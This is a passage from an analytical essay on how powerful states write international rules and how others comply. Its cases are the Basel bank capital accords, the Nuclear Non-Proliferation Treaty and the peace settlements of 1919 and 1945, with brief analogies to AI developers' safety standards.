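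The rule, published in July 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their *risk-weighted assets* by the end of 1992. To calculate these assets, a bank multiplied each loan by a percentage meant to reflect its risk and added up the results. The percentage for a loan to a government or a bank depended on whether the borrower's country belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the rich countries' organisation.

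| Borrower | Risk weight | Capital for a loan of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| A private company in any country | 100% | 8 million |
| An OECD government | 0% | None |
| Another government, in foreign currency | 100% | 8 million |
| An OECD bank | 20% | 1.6 million |
| Another bank, for up to one year | 20% | 1.6 million |
| Another bank, for longer | 100% | 8 million |

These risk weights favoured the governments whose supervisors had written them, because banks could lend to those governments without holding any capital against the loans. They were also a poor guide to risk. Turkey belonged to the OECD and Singapore did not, so a bank needed no capital for a $100 million loan to the Turkish government but $8 million for the same loan to the government of Singapore.

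Banks in poorer countries could borrow more cheaply for eleven months than for two years, because the shorter loan tied up a fifth as much of the lender's capital. Critics later blamed this for some of the short-term lending that lenders withdrew from East Asia during the 1997 financial crisis. The risk weights were probably not the main cause, because nervous lenders prefer short loans anyway. But the weights encouraged short-term borrowing, which proved dangerous to countries that had no seat on the Committee.

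Basel II, the revised accord of 2004, replaced the OECD test with credit ratings. An early draft could have made loans to Germany's mid-sized companies more expensive. Germany had a seat on the Committee, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder said in 2001 that it would not accept the draft. The Committee lowered the capital requirement for loans to smaller businesses. Other countries could comment on the drafts, but few could threaten to hold up the accord.

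### Why countries without a seat adopted the rule

A bank that wants to open a branch abroad needs permission from the foreign supervisor, who will ask whether the bank is competently supervised at home. Since 1991 American law has required the Federal Reserve to consider this when a foreign bank applies. A Kenyan regulator could write a better rule for Kenyan banks than the Basel one, but would then have to explain it to every foreign supervisor, investor and rating agency, who already understand what "Basel-compliant" means. Even the United States has this incentive. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) gives the opinion of foreign regulators as one reason for American banks to follow the standards.

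Since 1999, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have added pressure by assessing countries' bank supervision against the Committee's Core Principles, a list of basic requirements first published in 1997. Supervisors from outside the Group of Ten helped write the principles, so the process was less exclusive than it was for the capital rule. A country can do well in an assessment without adopting the newest capital standards, but regulators may still expect that adopting them will make a good impression.

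The later accords fit poorer countries badly. They let large banks calculate risk with their own statistical models, which a small supervisory agency can hardly check, and they rely on credit ratings that few local companies have. *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), edited by Emily Jones, examines why regulators in Africa, Asia and Latin America adopted parts of them anyway. Some politicians wanted to attract foreign capital, some banks wanted to expand abroad, and regulators wanted the respect of their counterparts in other countries. Advice from the IMF and World Bank also encouraged adoption.

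Rwanda, which hoped to become a financial centre, adopted demanding standards although its banks were small and simple. Ethiopia kept foreign banks out, directed much of its lending through state banks and largely ignored the later accords. Hurd's account of self-interest roughly predicts this, since Ethiopia had little to gain from impressing foreign investors. But Ethiopia's government also disagreed with the idea of banking behind the standards, so it may have lacked both an incentive to adopt them and a belief in them.

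### Capital that existed on paper

After the financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand promised to bring their financial systems up to international standards. In *Governing Finance* (2008), Andrew Walter found a good deal of what he called "mock compliance", in which governments passed the rules but supervisors let banks and companies carry on much as before. South Korea went furthest towards real reform.

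A bank can easily fake its capital ratio if its supervisor helps. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 million and capital of 90 million, a ratio of 9 percent, when the legal minimum is 8 percent. Borrowers have stopped paying on loans of 100 million, and the bank will recover only half. If the bank admits the loss of 50 million, its capital falls to 40 million and its ratio to about 4.2 percent. If the supervisor lets it classify the loans as sound, it still reports 9 percent and appears to meet the minimum.

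Walter expected mock compliance where a standard was expensive for local firms and outsiders could not easily see a breach. Bank supervision met both conditions. Honest accounting might have closed banks and bankrupted their best-connected borrowers, and foreign investors could read a bank's published capital ratio but not its loan files. Governments complied better with an IMF standard for publishing economic statistics, which cost local firms little and let anyone check whether the figures had been published. This suggests that foreign pressure mainly changed practices that foreigners could observe.

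"For the English to See", by Rebecca Engebretsen and Ricardo Soares de Oliveira in Jones's book, describes a similar pattern in Angola. The title is a Portuguese expression for something done for show. Angolan banks needed foreign banks to handle their dollar payments, which gave the regulator a reason to adopt international standards, but enforcing them would have hurt banks with powerful owners.

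Banks in the Committee's founding countries also reported capital ratios that were less reliable than they seemed. The Committee had let banks use their own models to measure trading risks from the late 1990s, and Basel II extended this to loans. During the crisis of 2007 to 2009, investors stopped believing the resulting ratios. The Committee later found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. These banks were mostly following the rules as written, unlike the Asian banks whose supervisors ignored bad loans, but outsiders had the same difficulty telling how much capital the banks really had.

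### How the authors treated their own rules

In September 1993 the Basel Committee confirmed that the Group of Ten's large international banks had met the first accord's minimum capital requirement, though it was judging its own members. Basel III, the much stricter response to the financial crisis, gave members more reason to deviate. From 2012 to 2016, teams of supervisors from other member countries compared each member's capital regulations with the Basel text and published a grade of compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

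In December 2014 the Committee graded the European Union, alone among its members, "materially non-compliant". Nine of the countries on the Committee belonged to the EU. EU law exempted banks from holding capital against the risk that a customer's declining creditworthiness would reduce the value of a derivatives contract, if the customer was, for example, an industrial company. It also required less capital for loans to small businesses than Basel III did. The United States was "largely compliant" overall, with a lower grade for its rules on securitisation, the packaging of loans into tradable securities.

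The Union faced no penalty, and when it revised its capital law in 2024, it kept the exemption for derivatives and the discount for small businesses.

The final part of Basel III has gone worse. The Committee completed it in 2017, revised its trading rules in 2019 and, after a pandemic delay, expected members to apply them from January 2023. American regulators did not publish a proposal until July 2023. Banking Dive reports that it would have raised the largest banks' requirements by 19 percent, and that the regulators later considered an increase of 9 percent. According to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), the 2023 plan failed because Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's governors opposed it.

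In March 2026 the regulators tried again with a package that would lower requirements. The Federal Reserve's board approved it for public comment by six votes to one. Michael Barr, who had led the earlier attempt, cast the dissenting vote and counted more than 20 places where the new proposal was materially weaker than Basel III.

One difference between Basel III and the American proposal concerns banks that calculate trading risk with their own models. Suppose the Committee's standard formula requires $100 million in capital for a bank whose only business is trading. If the bank's model gives $50 million, Basel III requires $72.5 million, because models may not reduce the total below 72.5 percent of the formula's result. The American proposal has no such floor for trading risk, so the bank would need only $50 million. If the model gives $120 million, Basel III requires the full $120 million,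 but the American proposal would cap the requirement at the formula's $100 million.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, considers the deviations from Basel III "modest". Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, points out that the largest one is stricter than the standard, since American banks could no longer use their own models for loans. Another follows from an American law that forbids regulators to rely on credit ratings. Bowman also questioned whether the United States should belong to a global body that demanded "blind adherence". Few regulators outside the Committee could risk saying that, because their banks need the standard to work abroad.

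The disagreement is hard to settle by looking at the total cut in capital requirements. The package would reduce the largest banks' core capital requirement by 4.8 percent, but Barr notes that this figure includes changes to American stress tests, which are not part of Basel III. The regulators say banks would still have far more capital than before the financial crisis (Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026). Barr's objection to the missing floor does not depend on the total, because the floor was one of the main reforms the members had agreed on. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote before the end of the year (Schroeder's *Bowman*, 2026).

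The European Union has applied Basel III since January 2025, except for the trading rules, which it has postponed twice, to January 2027. Both times it cited slow progress elsewhere, especially in the United States, though Canada and Japan had already put the rules into force. The European Commission had no postponements left, so its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) offered banks relief until the end of 2029, unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected. A bank whose trading requirement rises from €100 million to €140 million under the new rules may apply a multiplier that cancels the increase, but if its requirement falls to €90 million, it keeps the reduction.

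*European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the Commission also intends to make lasting changes to stay level with the United States. Barr had warned in March that American deviations could start a "race to the bottom". By then, the Commission had been citing American delay for nearly two years.

European law lets the Commission relax the trading rules if other countries deviate significantly from the agreed rules, and OpenAI's framework has a similar clause about rivals. The threat that Europe would relax its rules did little to keep the United States to the agreement. If European banks hold less capital, American banks face slightly tougher competition, while European taxpayers bear much of the risk of a bank failure.

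### What changed when new members joined

In 2009, after a crisis that began in the founders' banks, the Committee admitted fourteen new jurisdictions. Most were large emerging economies, though Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore were already rich. The newcomers' published grades for Basel III's capital rules look much better than those of the two most powerful older members.

| | Compliant | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |
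|---|---|---|---|
| Members before 2009 | Canada, Japan, Switzerland | United States | European Union |
| Admitted in 2009 | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, India, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey | Indonesia, South Korea | None |

It is unclear whether helping to write the rules makes countries obey them. The Committee graded no countries before 2009, so there is no earlier record for comparison. Several newcomers had already been following Basel standards for years, and the Committee may have found it easier to invite countries that did.

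Besides getting a vote, members promise to apply the standards in full to their international banks and submit to a published review. Many jurisdictions changed their regulations during the reviews to bring them closer to the Basel text, so the final grade partly measured how willing they were to make corrections before publication. A country with no vote might have made the same corrections if the Committee had threatened to publish its grade.

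Domestic politics also matters. European capital rules need approval from a parliament and a council of national governments, and they apply to thousands of banks, including small local lenders that Basel III was never designed for. A central bank that can issue its own regulations has fewer people to persuade. Many of the newcomers' banks also used few complicated models or derivatives, so some of the most contested rules burdened them less.

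A country could also get a good grade while complying only on paper, because the reviewers judged its regulations and not how supervisors enforced them. India was rated "compliant" in June 2015. Later that year its central bank began examining banks' loan books and found many bad loans that they had been treating as sound. The reported share of bad loans rose from less than 5 percent in March 2015 to more than 11 percent three years later. Some of those loans went bad in the meantime, but the examination showed that India's capital ratios had been less reliable than one would expect from its regulations.

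The newcomers' record since the reviews is somewhat better evidence of commitment, because the final trading and lending rules are expensive and few countries have been penalized for delay. China put its version into force in January 2024, a year before the European Union applied most of its own. But China also has reasons unrelated to its seat, including its largest banks' desire to expand abroad.

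The reviews seem to have affected countries unevenly. Countries that wanted to prove themselves to foreign supervisors and investors corrected their regulations before the grades came out. The European Union received the worst grade on the list but kept the rules responsible for it, since no foreign supervisor was likely to shut out its banks.

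## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) contains an exemption for the countries that wrote it. It sets no date by which a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 must give up its weapons, while every other member promises never to acquire any. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified.

About 190 states have nevertheless joined. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, a number that *Durable institution under fire?* describes as remarkable.

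### Two identical drafts

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a treaty in 1965. They disagreed mainly about West Germany, according to a history released by the U.S. Department of State (2018). The American draft would have allowed a NATO force in which several allies, including West Germany, shared control of nuclear missiles. The Soviet draft was meant to rule out such a force.

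By the autumn of 1966 the Americans were ready to give up the shared force, and the two governments settled the central articles in private. In Article I, nuclear-armed members promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. In Article II, the other members promise not to receive or make them. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) records in its declassified history that America's allies knew about the talks but had no say in the wording. The German chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, publicly attacked the American negotiator, William Foster. The Americans then gave their allies written interpretations of the text. Under one of these, the United States could still station its own weapons on their territory.

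India had even less influence. In 1966 it tried to launch a rival draft on behalf of countries outside both blocs. That draft would have added a halt to the production of bomb material, inspections for all countries, and nuclear disarmament. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that American diplomats "nipped in the bud" the Indian move.

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union gave a disarmament committee in Geneva separate but identical drafts, because the Soviet Union would not submit a joint one. They left the article on inspections blank. Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, said the issue was "not whether some have nuclear weapons while others do not" but whether nations would stop a bad situation from getting worse.

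The drafts required little of the two superpowers that wrote them. Neither wanted to give nuclear weapons to other countries, and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) had already concluded that the shared NATO nuclear force would not go ahead. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was shallow for the superpowers, meaning that it required little change from what they would have done anyway, but deep for any country that might otherwise have built a nuclear weapon.

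### What the other states won

The superpowers needed other countries to sign, so they made concessions between August 1967 and the signing in July 1968.

| Subject | What many other states wanted | August 1967 drafts | Treaty as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear technology | Assured access | A right to use it and exchange information | Also exchange of equipment and materials |
| Disarmament | A link to specific steps, such as a ban on tests | A statement of intent in the preamble | A duty to negotiate "in good faith" |
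| Duration | A limit, or a way out if disarmament stalled | Unlimited | 25 years, then a majority vote on extension |
| Inspections | The same for everyone | Left blank | Only for states without weapons |
| Protection from nuclear attack | A guarantee | None | None, but a separate Security Council resolution |

Article VI's duty to negotiate has no deadline and doesn't specify a number of weapons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes it as general language about a long-range goal, which the nuclear powers accepted to get the deal. A nuclear power can therefore go decades without dismantling anything and still claim to comply, much as a developer can claim to have done "appropriate" testing under a rule that doesn't define the word.

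The 25-year limit on the treaty's duration was worth more to the states without nuclear weapons, because the nuclear powers would later need their votes once more. Italy and Japan had wanted a right to leave if the nuclear powers made no progress towards disarmament within five years. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Italian ambassador that the Soviet Union would never accept this and that Italy seemed to be rejecting the whole idea of non-proliferation.

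Members without nuclear weapons won very little on inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert nuclear material to bombs, and Canada complained that requiring inspections only of these members was discriminatory. The United States and Britain offered to open some of their civilian sites to inspectors, but the Soviet Union refused to admit any. Each nuclear-armed member can veto any amendment, so the other members cannot vote to make the terms more equal.

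### Who joined, cheated and gave up

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and all three are known or presumed to have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, was suspected of hiding plutonium in the early 1990s, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* states that North Korea is the only member to have left and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

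Some treaty members have secretly tried to build nuclear weapons. Iraq ran a weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Libya secretly bought equipment for enriching uranium and gave it up in 2003. In response to Iraq, the IAEA approved an Additional Protocol in 1997 that lets inspectors look beyond declared sites, but members can decline to sign it.

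Other countries gave up nuclear weapons they already had. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons, joined as non-nuclear-weapon states by the end of 1994, and sent the warheads to Russia.

South Africa illustrates the selection problem. Its government had already decided to disarm, so joining the treaty confirmed that decision and let inspectors verify it, but can hardly have caused it. Most of the treaty's members never wanted a bomb or could not have built one, so counting them as successes would greatly exaggerate the treaty's effect.

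### Whether the treaty reduced the pursuit of weapons

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the possibility that NPT members were more cooperative to begin with. They used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to make such commitments, then compared NPT members with non-members that seemed about equally willing to join. Ratifying the treaty was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons.

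The treaty's inspections may deter cheating by making other states more likely to find out about it. Domestic politics may also help, since a leader who wants a bomb has to overcome opponents at home who can point to the country's commitment.

Comparing members with non-members has a weakness that better statistics may not fix. A country that generally joins treaties could still refuse this one because it feared a neighbour, and the same fear could lead it to want a bomb. India had much to do with both Pakistan's decision to stay out and its desire for a bomb. Almost every state has now joined, so few non-members are left for comparison. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether any such study can isolate the treaty's effect, and notes that earlier studies reached conflicting results.

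### Cooperation between rivals

Another explanation gives most of the credit to the superpowers. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the familiar accounts of the treaty as a fair bargain and as a cartel. In its model, most countries will do without a bomb as long as their neighbours do too, but a few want one regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them.

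Suppose 100 countries could build a bomb, and stopping each one would cost the superpowers $10 billion in sanctions, bribes and damaged alliances. If 95 willingly abstain, stopping the other five would cost $50 billion. Forcing all 100 would cost $1 trillion, and the superpowers would probably not try. They can afford coercion only because the treaty's bargain satisfies most countries, but the bargain would also collapse if nobody stopped the remaining five.

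The superpowers have to act together because each could otherwise exploit the other's restraint. If the United States threatened to abandon an ally that wanted a bomb, the ally might turn to Moscow for protection, so the threat would work only if Moscow also refused to help. Coe and Vaynman found support for this account in records of the negotiations and in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

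In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that this account makes the superpowers look too consistent. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany), and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. The United States also made allowances for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan a valuable ally, the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of US objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

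These exceptions suggest that the superpowers enforced the rule when it suited them, which weakens the claim that they enforced a common rule. But Coe and Vaynman's central point still holds, and it is compatible with Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding. If the treaty makes some countries less likely to want a bomb, the superpowers have fewer countries to coerce.

### The case for alliances

Sceptics doubt that the treaty matters much. A country under American protection has less need for its own bomb and a lot to lose by building one. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, describes this as a long-standing exchange in which the United States defends its partners and they explicitly renounce nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Reassuring U.S. Allies and Preventing Nuclear Proliferation* suggests that such relationships have probably shut down more active weapons programmes than the treaty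 has.

Taiwan is good evidence for the sceptics. It ratified the treaty in 1970 but secretly worked towards a bomb until the United States forced it to stop in 1988. South Korea abandoned a weapons programme in the 1970s, also under American pressure. The United States demanded that it ratify the treaty as well, so the treaty's effect is hard to separate from the alliance's.

Argentina and Brazil fit the theory less well. The two rivals had no American nuclear guarantee like the one covering South Korea. They ended their military programmes after returning to civilian rule, began inspecting each other's sites in 1991 and joined the treaty only later. Neither an alliance nor the treaty seems to have been the main reason they stopped.

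If American protection keeps allies from building nuclear weapons, some of them can be expected to reconsider when they stop trusting it. Chatham House's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025) reports that American allies are beginning to reconsider under President Trump. Ukraine's experience has added to their doubts. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up its inherited nuclear weapons, but later invaded. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* cautions that Ukraine never had a proper nuclear deterrent, so keeping the warheads might not have protected it.

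Considering a nuclear weapon is still far short of building one. If the allies keep losing confidence in the United States but stay in the treaty, that would be better evidence of the treaty's own influence than their compliance so far.

### The suppliers' club

India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the treaty, so the test did not violate it. Seven countries that sold nuclear technology, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Canada, responded by agreeing on common conditions for their exports. France was outside the treaty until 1992. The seven became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

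The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences. They matter because a country that wants a reactor usually has to buy much of the equipment or fuel from a member. Since 1992, members have been expected to sell these only to countries that accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, with an exemption for the five recognised nuclear powers. Most buyers have no vote in the group. Like a browser maker, the group controls something others need, so it was able to add a condition that the treaty's members had never agreed to.

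The Nuclear Suppliers Group can waive its conditions. By 2008 India was short of uranium for its reactors, and the United States wanted closer relations with it. India offered to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, keep its military ones closed and continue its voluntary pause in testing. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted the American proposal to exempt India. They gave way in September 2008 after heavy pressure from Washington, and India could again buy fuel and reactors while keeping its nuclear weapons.

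Supporters of the exception for India argued that some inspections there were better than none. But countries that had joined the treaty had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for nuclear trade, and India now had both the weapons and the trade. The exception also encouraged Pakistan to ask for the same treatment, though no country left the treaty in protest.

### Whether broken promises drive members away

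Many diplomats argue that other states will stop complying if the nuclear powers do not disarm. The argument is plausible, because those states joined partly in return for the disarmament pledge in Article VI. Testing it requires distinguishing complaints, such as voting against the nuclear powers, boycotting a meeting or signing a rival treaty, from defection, which means leaving the NPT, hiding nuclear material or starting to build a bomb.

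The states without nuclear weapons had their best chance to enforce the disarmament clause in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ran out. According to *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025), a large majority wanted to make any extension conditional on progress towards disarmament. The United States and several allies defeated them with "diplomatic arm-twisting and divide-and-rule tactics", and the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. The decision came with promises, including a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Governments finished negotiating the ban on time, but it has never come into force.

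Craig and colleagues attribute the American victory to the collapse of the Soviet Union. During the Cold War a reluctant state could threaten to move closer to the other superpower, but by 1995 it no longer had that option. The United States got its way while refusing a firmer commitment, contrary to some theorists' view that strong states win consent by binding themselves. The treaty will never again come up for renewal, so the states that lost the argument no longer have their leverage.

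They have complained ever since. Members review the treaty at a conference about every five years, and the last three, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes how the latest one failed. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". RIA Novosti reported that the Russian foreign ministry did not consider the failure a tragedy.

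These failures are poor evidence that anger over disarmament is destroying the treaty. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian power station it had occupied. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that each deadlock was over a single regional issue. Because the conferences seek consensus, a dispute between two governments can prevent an agreement that nearly everyone else would accept. However, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) notes that disarmament remains one of the main divisions among the treaty's members.

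The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a clearer protest. It bans the weapons for everyone, and 122 states voted to adopt it. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, counts 101 states behind it. No nuclear-armed state has joined. But the ban's supporters have not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they promise again in the new treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. They object that the nuclear powers have not kept a rule that the supporters themselves still accept.

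Defections do not follow the size of the nuclear arsenals either. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 38,000 warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, yet dozens of states joined in those years. When North Korea left in 2003, the total had fallen by more than half. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) found that many forecasts of a chain of new nuclear states took little account of research on why countries had given up weapons.

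The nuclear powers' broken promise to disarm has not led other members to build bombs, but it has given some of them a reason to refuse stricter inspections. Brazil keeps its original commitments but has refused to sign the Additional Protocol, and it said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no new restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the nuclear powers have a weak claim to set the rules because their conduct does not match the treaty's declared goals.

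## Peace settlements of 1919 and 1945 designed by the victors

The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons are also the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, where any one of them can veto a decision. Their seats date from the Allied victory in the Second World War. The victors of 1945 wrote rules for almost every other country, including those they had defeated, and most of the organisations they founded still exist. The victors of the First World War also tried to write lasting rules in 1919, but their settlement collapsed within twenty years.

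### Why a victor might accept limits

The political scientist John Ikenberry tried to explain the difference in *After Victory* (2001). A country that has won a major war can dominate the others, withdraw from their affairs, or use its power to build a lasting order. Domination takes effort because other countries resist it, and it gets harder as they recover from the war. A victor that expects its lead to fade therefore has a reason to settle the rules early. Weaker countries will accept those rules more willingly if the victor also limits what it can do to them.

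Suppose a victor and the weaker countries have ten disputes in each of the five decades after a war. Without rules, the victor wins eight in the first decade and one fewer in each later decade, for a total of 30 out of 50. Under rules that let it win six every decade, it also wins 30, but without paying for threats and garrisons. The weaker countries win 20 either way, but the rules let them win more of those early, when they are least able to protect themselves.

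Each side would at some point do better by breaking the deal. In the first decade the victor could win eight disputes instead of six, and in the fifth the weaker countries could win six instead of four. Ikenberry's solution is "binding" institutions, such as alliances and organisations with regular meetings and votes, which give weaker countries a say and become hard to leave. He thinks democracies can make such commitments more credibly, partly because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials. In *Crisis of the Old Order*, a chapter of a later book, he describes security and open markets as "services" that the United States provided to other countries as part of the bargain.

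The argument could apply to AI developers too. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic expect Pellam to catch up, they might gain by giving it a vote on their standards now, because Pellam would then be more likely to keep following the standards once it was ahead.

### Versailles and 1945

Germany had almost no part in writing the Treaty of Versailles. In May 1919 the Allies gave the German delegates a finished draft and accepted only written comments. The Allies made a few changes and threatened to resume the war if Germany did not sign. Woodrow Wilson had insisted that the treaty create a League of Nations to settle later disputes, but the US Senate rejected the treaty, so the United States, the strongest of the victors, never joined the League.

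German compliance roughly followed the pattern Hurd expects from coercion. The treaty limited the army to 100,000 men and banned tanks and military aircraft, which Germany secretly tested in the Soviet Union during the 1920s. Allied arms inspectors left in 1927, and the last occupying troops left the Rhineland, in western Germany, in 1930. Hitler openly reintroduced conscription in 1935.

However, giving Germany a say in the rules might not have saved the settlement. Germany negotiated the Locarno treaties of 1925 as an equal and agreed in them to keep its troops out of the Rhineland. When Hitler sent troops there in 1936, he broke both the Locarno agreement and the Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies had dictated.

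The defeated countries had even less say in 1945. Germany and Japan had no delegates at the conference that wrote the UN Charter. In 1946 American officials drafted a constitution for occupied Japan in about a week. Japan left it unamended for more than seventy years after the occupation ended, although its governments interpreted the ban on armed forces loosely enough to build a strong military. The larger contrast with 1919 came afterwards, when the victors let their former enemies into the organisations they were building. West Germany helped found the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and joined NATO in 1955.

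Much else differed between the two settlements.

| | After 1919 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| American role | Stayed out of the League | Joined the UN and NATO and kept troops in Europe and Japan |
| Occupation | The Rhineland only, until 1930 | All of Germany and Japan |
| Shared enemy | None that united the victors with Germany | The Soviet Union, for West Germany and Japan |
| Money | Germany owed large reparations | About $13 billion in American aid to Western Europe |

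Two cases that differ in so many ways cannot show how much American restraint mattered. An occupied country has little chance to rebel, and one that fears the Soviet Union has its own reason to stay close to the United States. In his review *Pushing Restraint* (2001), the historian J. M. Roberts makes the broader complaint that Ikenberry's book contains too little history.

The end of the Cold War was a better test because it removed the Soviet threat. America's alliances did not weaken, although some theorists had expected them to, and NATO gained members. Ikenberry's *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* credits the binding effect of the institutions. But several of the new members still feared Russia, and the old ones still got American protection cheaply, so members still had self-interested reasons to belong.

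### What smaller countries won at San Francisco

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China drafted an outline of the UN Charter in 1944. When delegates from fifty countries met in San Francisco the following spring to finish it, many objected to the veto. Australia led an attempt to remove it from decisions about settling disputes peacefully. The great powers made clear that there would be no organisation without the veto, and the Australian amendment failed, with many delegations abstaining.

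The smaller countries did win some concessions. The great powers confirmed that a veto could not stop the Council from discussing a dispute. The General Assembly, where each country has one vote, gained the right to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter. Latin American governments won a clause letting countries defend one another without waiting for the Council. The Charter also provided for a review after ten years, but the review conference has never met, and any permanent member could block an amendment, much as a nuclear power can under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

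The great powers also gave informal assurances that they would use the veto sparingly, as Hurd notes in *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (2005). Nobody could enforce these assurances, but other governments could quote them later. The veto fits Ikenberry's theory poorly, because it exempted the victors from the Council's most serious limits. Smaller countries mostly got the right to speak and to defend themselves.

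### How Libya undermined the sanctions

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. The United States and Britain blamed two Libyan agents and wanted to try them, but Libya refused to hand them over. In 1992 the Security Council banned flights to and from Libya and arms sales to it, and in 1993 it froze some Libyan assets. It exempted Libya's oil exports because several European countries depended on them.

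The sanctions on Libya bound every UN member, though most had no vote on the Security Council. The sponsors wanted the Council to look as if it spoke for the whole world. They had delayed their first resolution on Libya until Cuba and Yemen, two likely opponents, had finished their terms on the Council. That resolution then passed unanimously.

Libya's government did not deny the Council's authority but argued that the Council was violating its own principles by punishing Libya before a trial. It also argued that an aviation treaty allowed Libya to deal with its own suspects. It took these arguments to the International Court of Justice and to regional organisations. In 1994 it proposed that a Scottish court try the two suspects in The Hague, but the United States and Britain called the idea a "nonstarter".

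Most countries observed the sanctions for several years, but in June 1998 the Organization of African Unity resolved that its members could ignore the flight ban starting in September. In August, the United States and Britain proposed a trial under Scottish law in the Netherlands, much like the one they had rejected four years earlier. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions.

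The flights did little to help Libya, since there was no evidence that they carried much banned cargo. Hurd argues that the United States and Britain gave way because they feared for the Council's reputation. If dozens of governments openly ignored one set of sanctions, they might ignore the next too. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, thought the two countries had made themselves look like "the stubborn negative ones".

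In *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions*, Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2001) count Libya as a partial success and call the sanctions a central factor in bringing the suspects to trial. The United States and Britain got their trial, but Libya got a foreign venue, several years of delay and a written assurance that the investigation would not reach the suspects' superiors.

Sanctions also tend to erode as governments lose interest, so the flight ban might have collapsed without any argument from Libya. Hurd replies that Libya's case made the ban easier to break, because African governments could claim to be defending international law. They publicised their flights, which suggests they expected to justify them. It is harder to tell how many believed the argument. Most of these governments had their own reasons to side with Libya. For example, Libya had reportedly paid the Gambia's overdue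 UN contributions before a Gambian flight arrived.

Whatever their motives, the African governments had leverage that critics of the nuclear powers lack. The Council has no airline inspectors, so it depends on ordinary members to carry out a flight ban. The African governments could hurt the Council just by letting planes take off. This leverage changed the offer to Libya, but it did not change the veto or give Africa a permanent seat.

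### Votes at the International Monetary Fund

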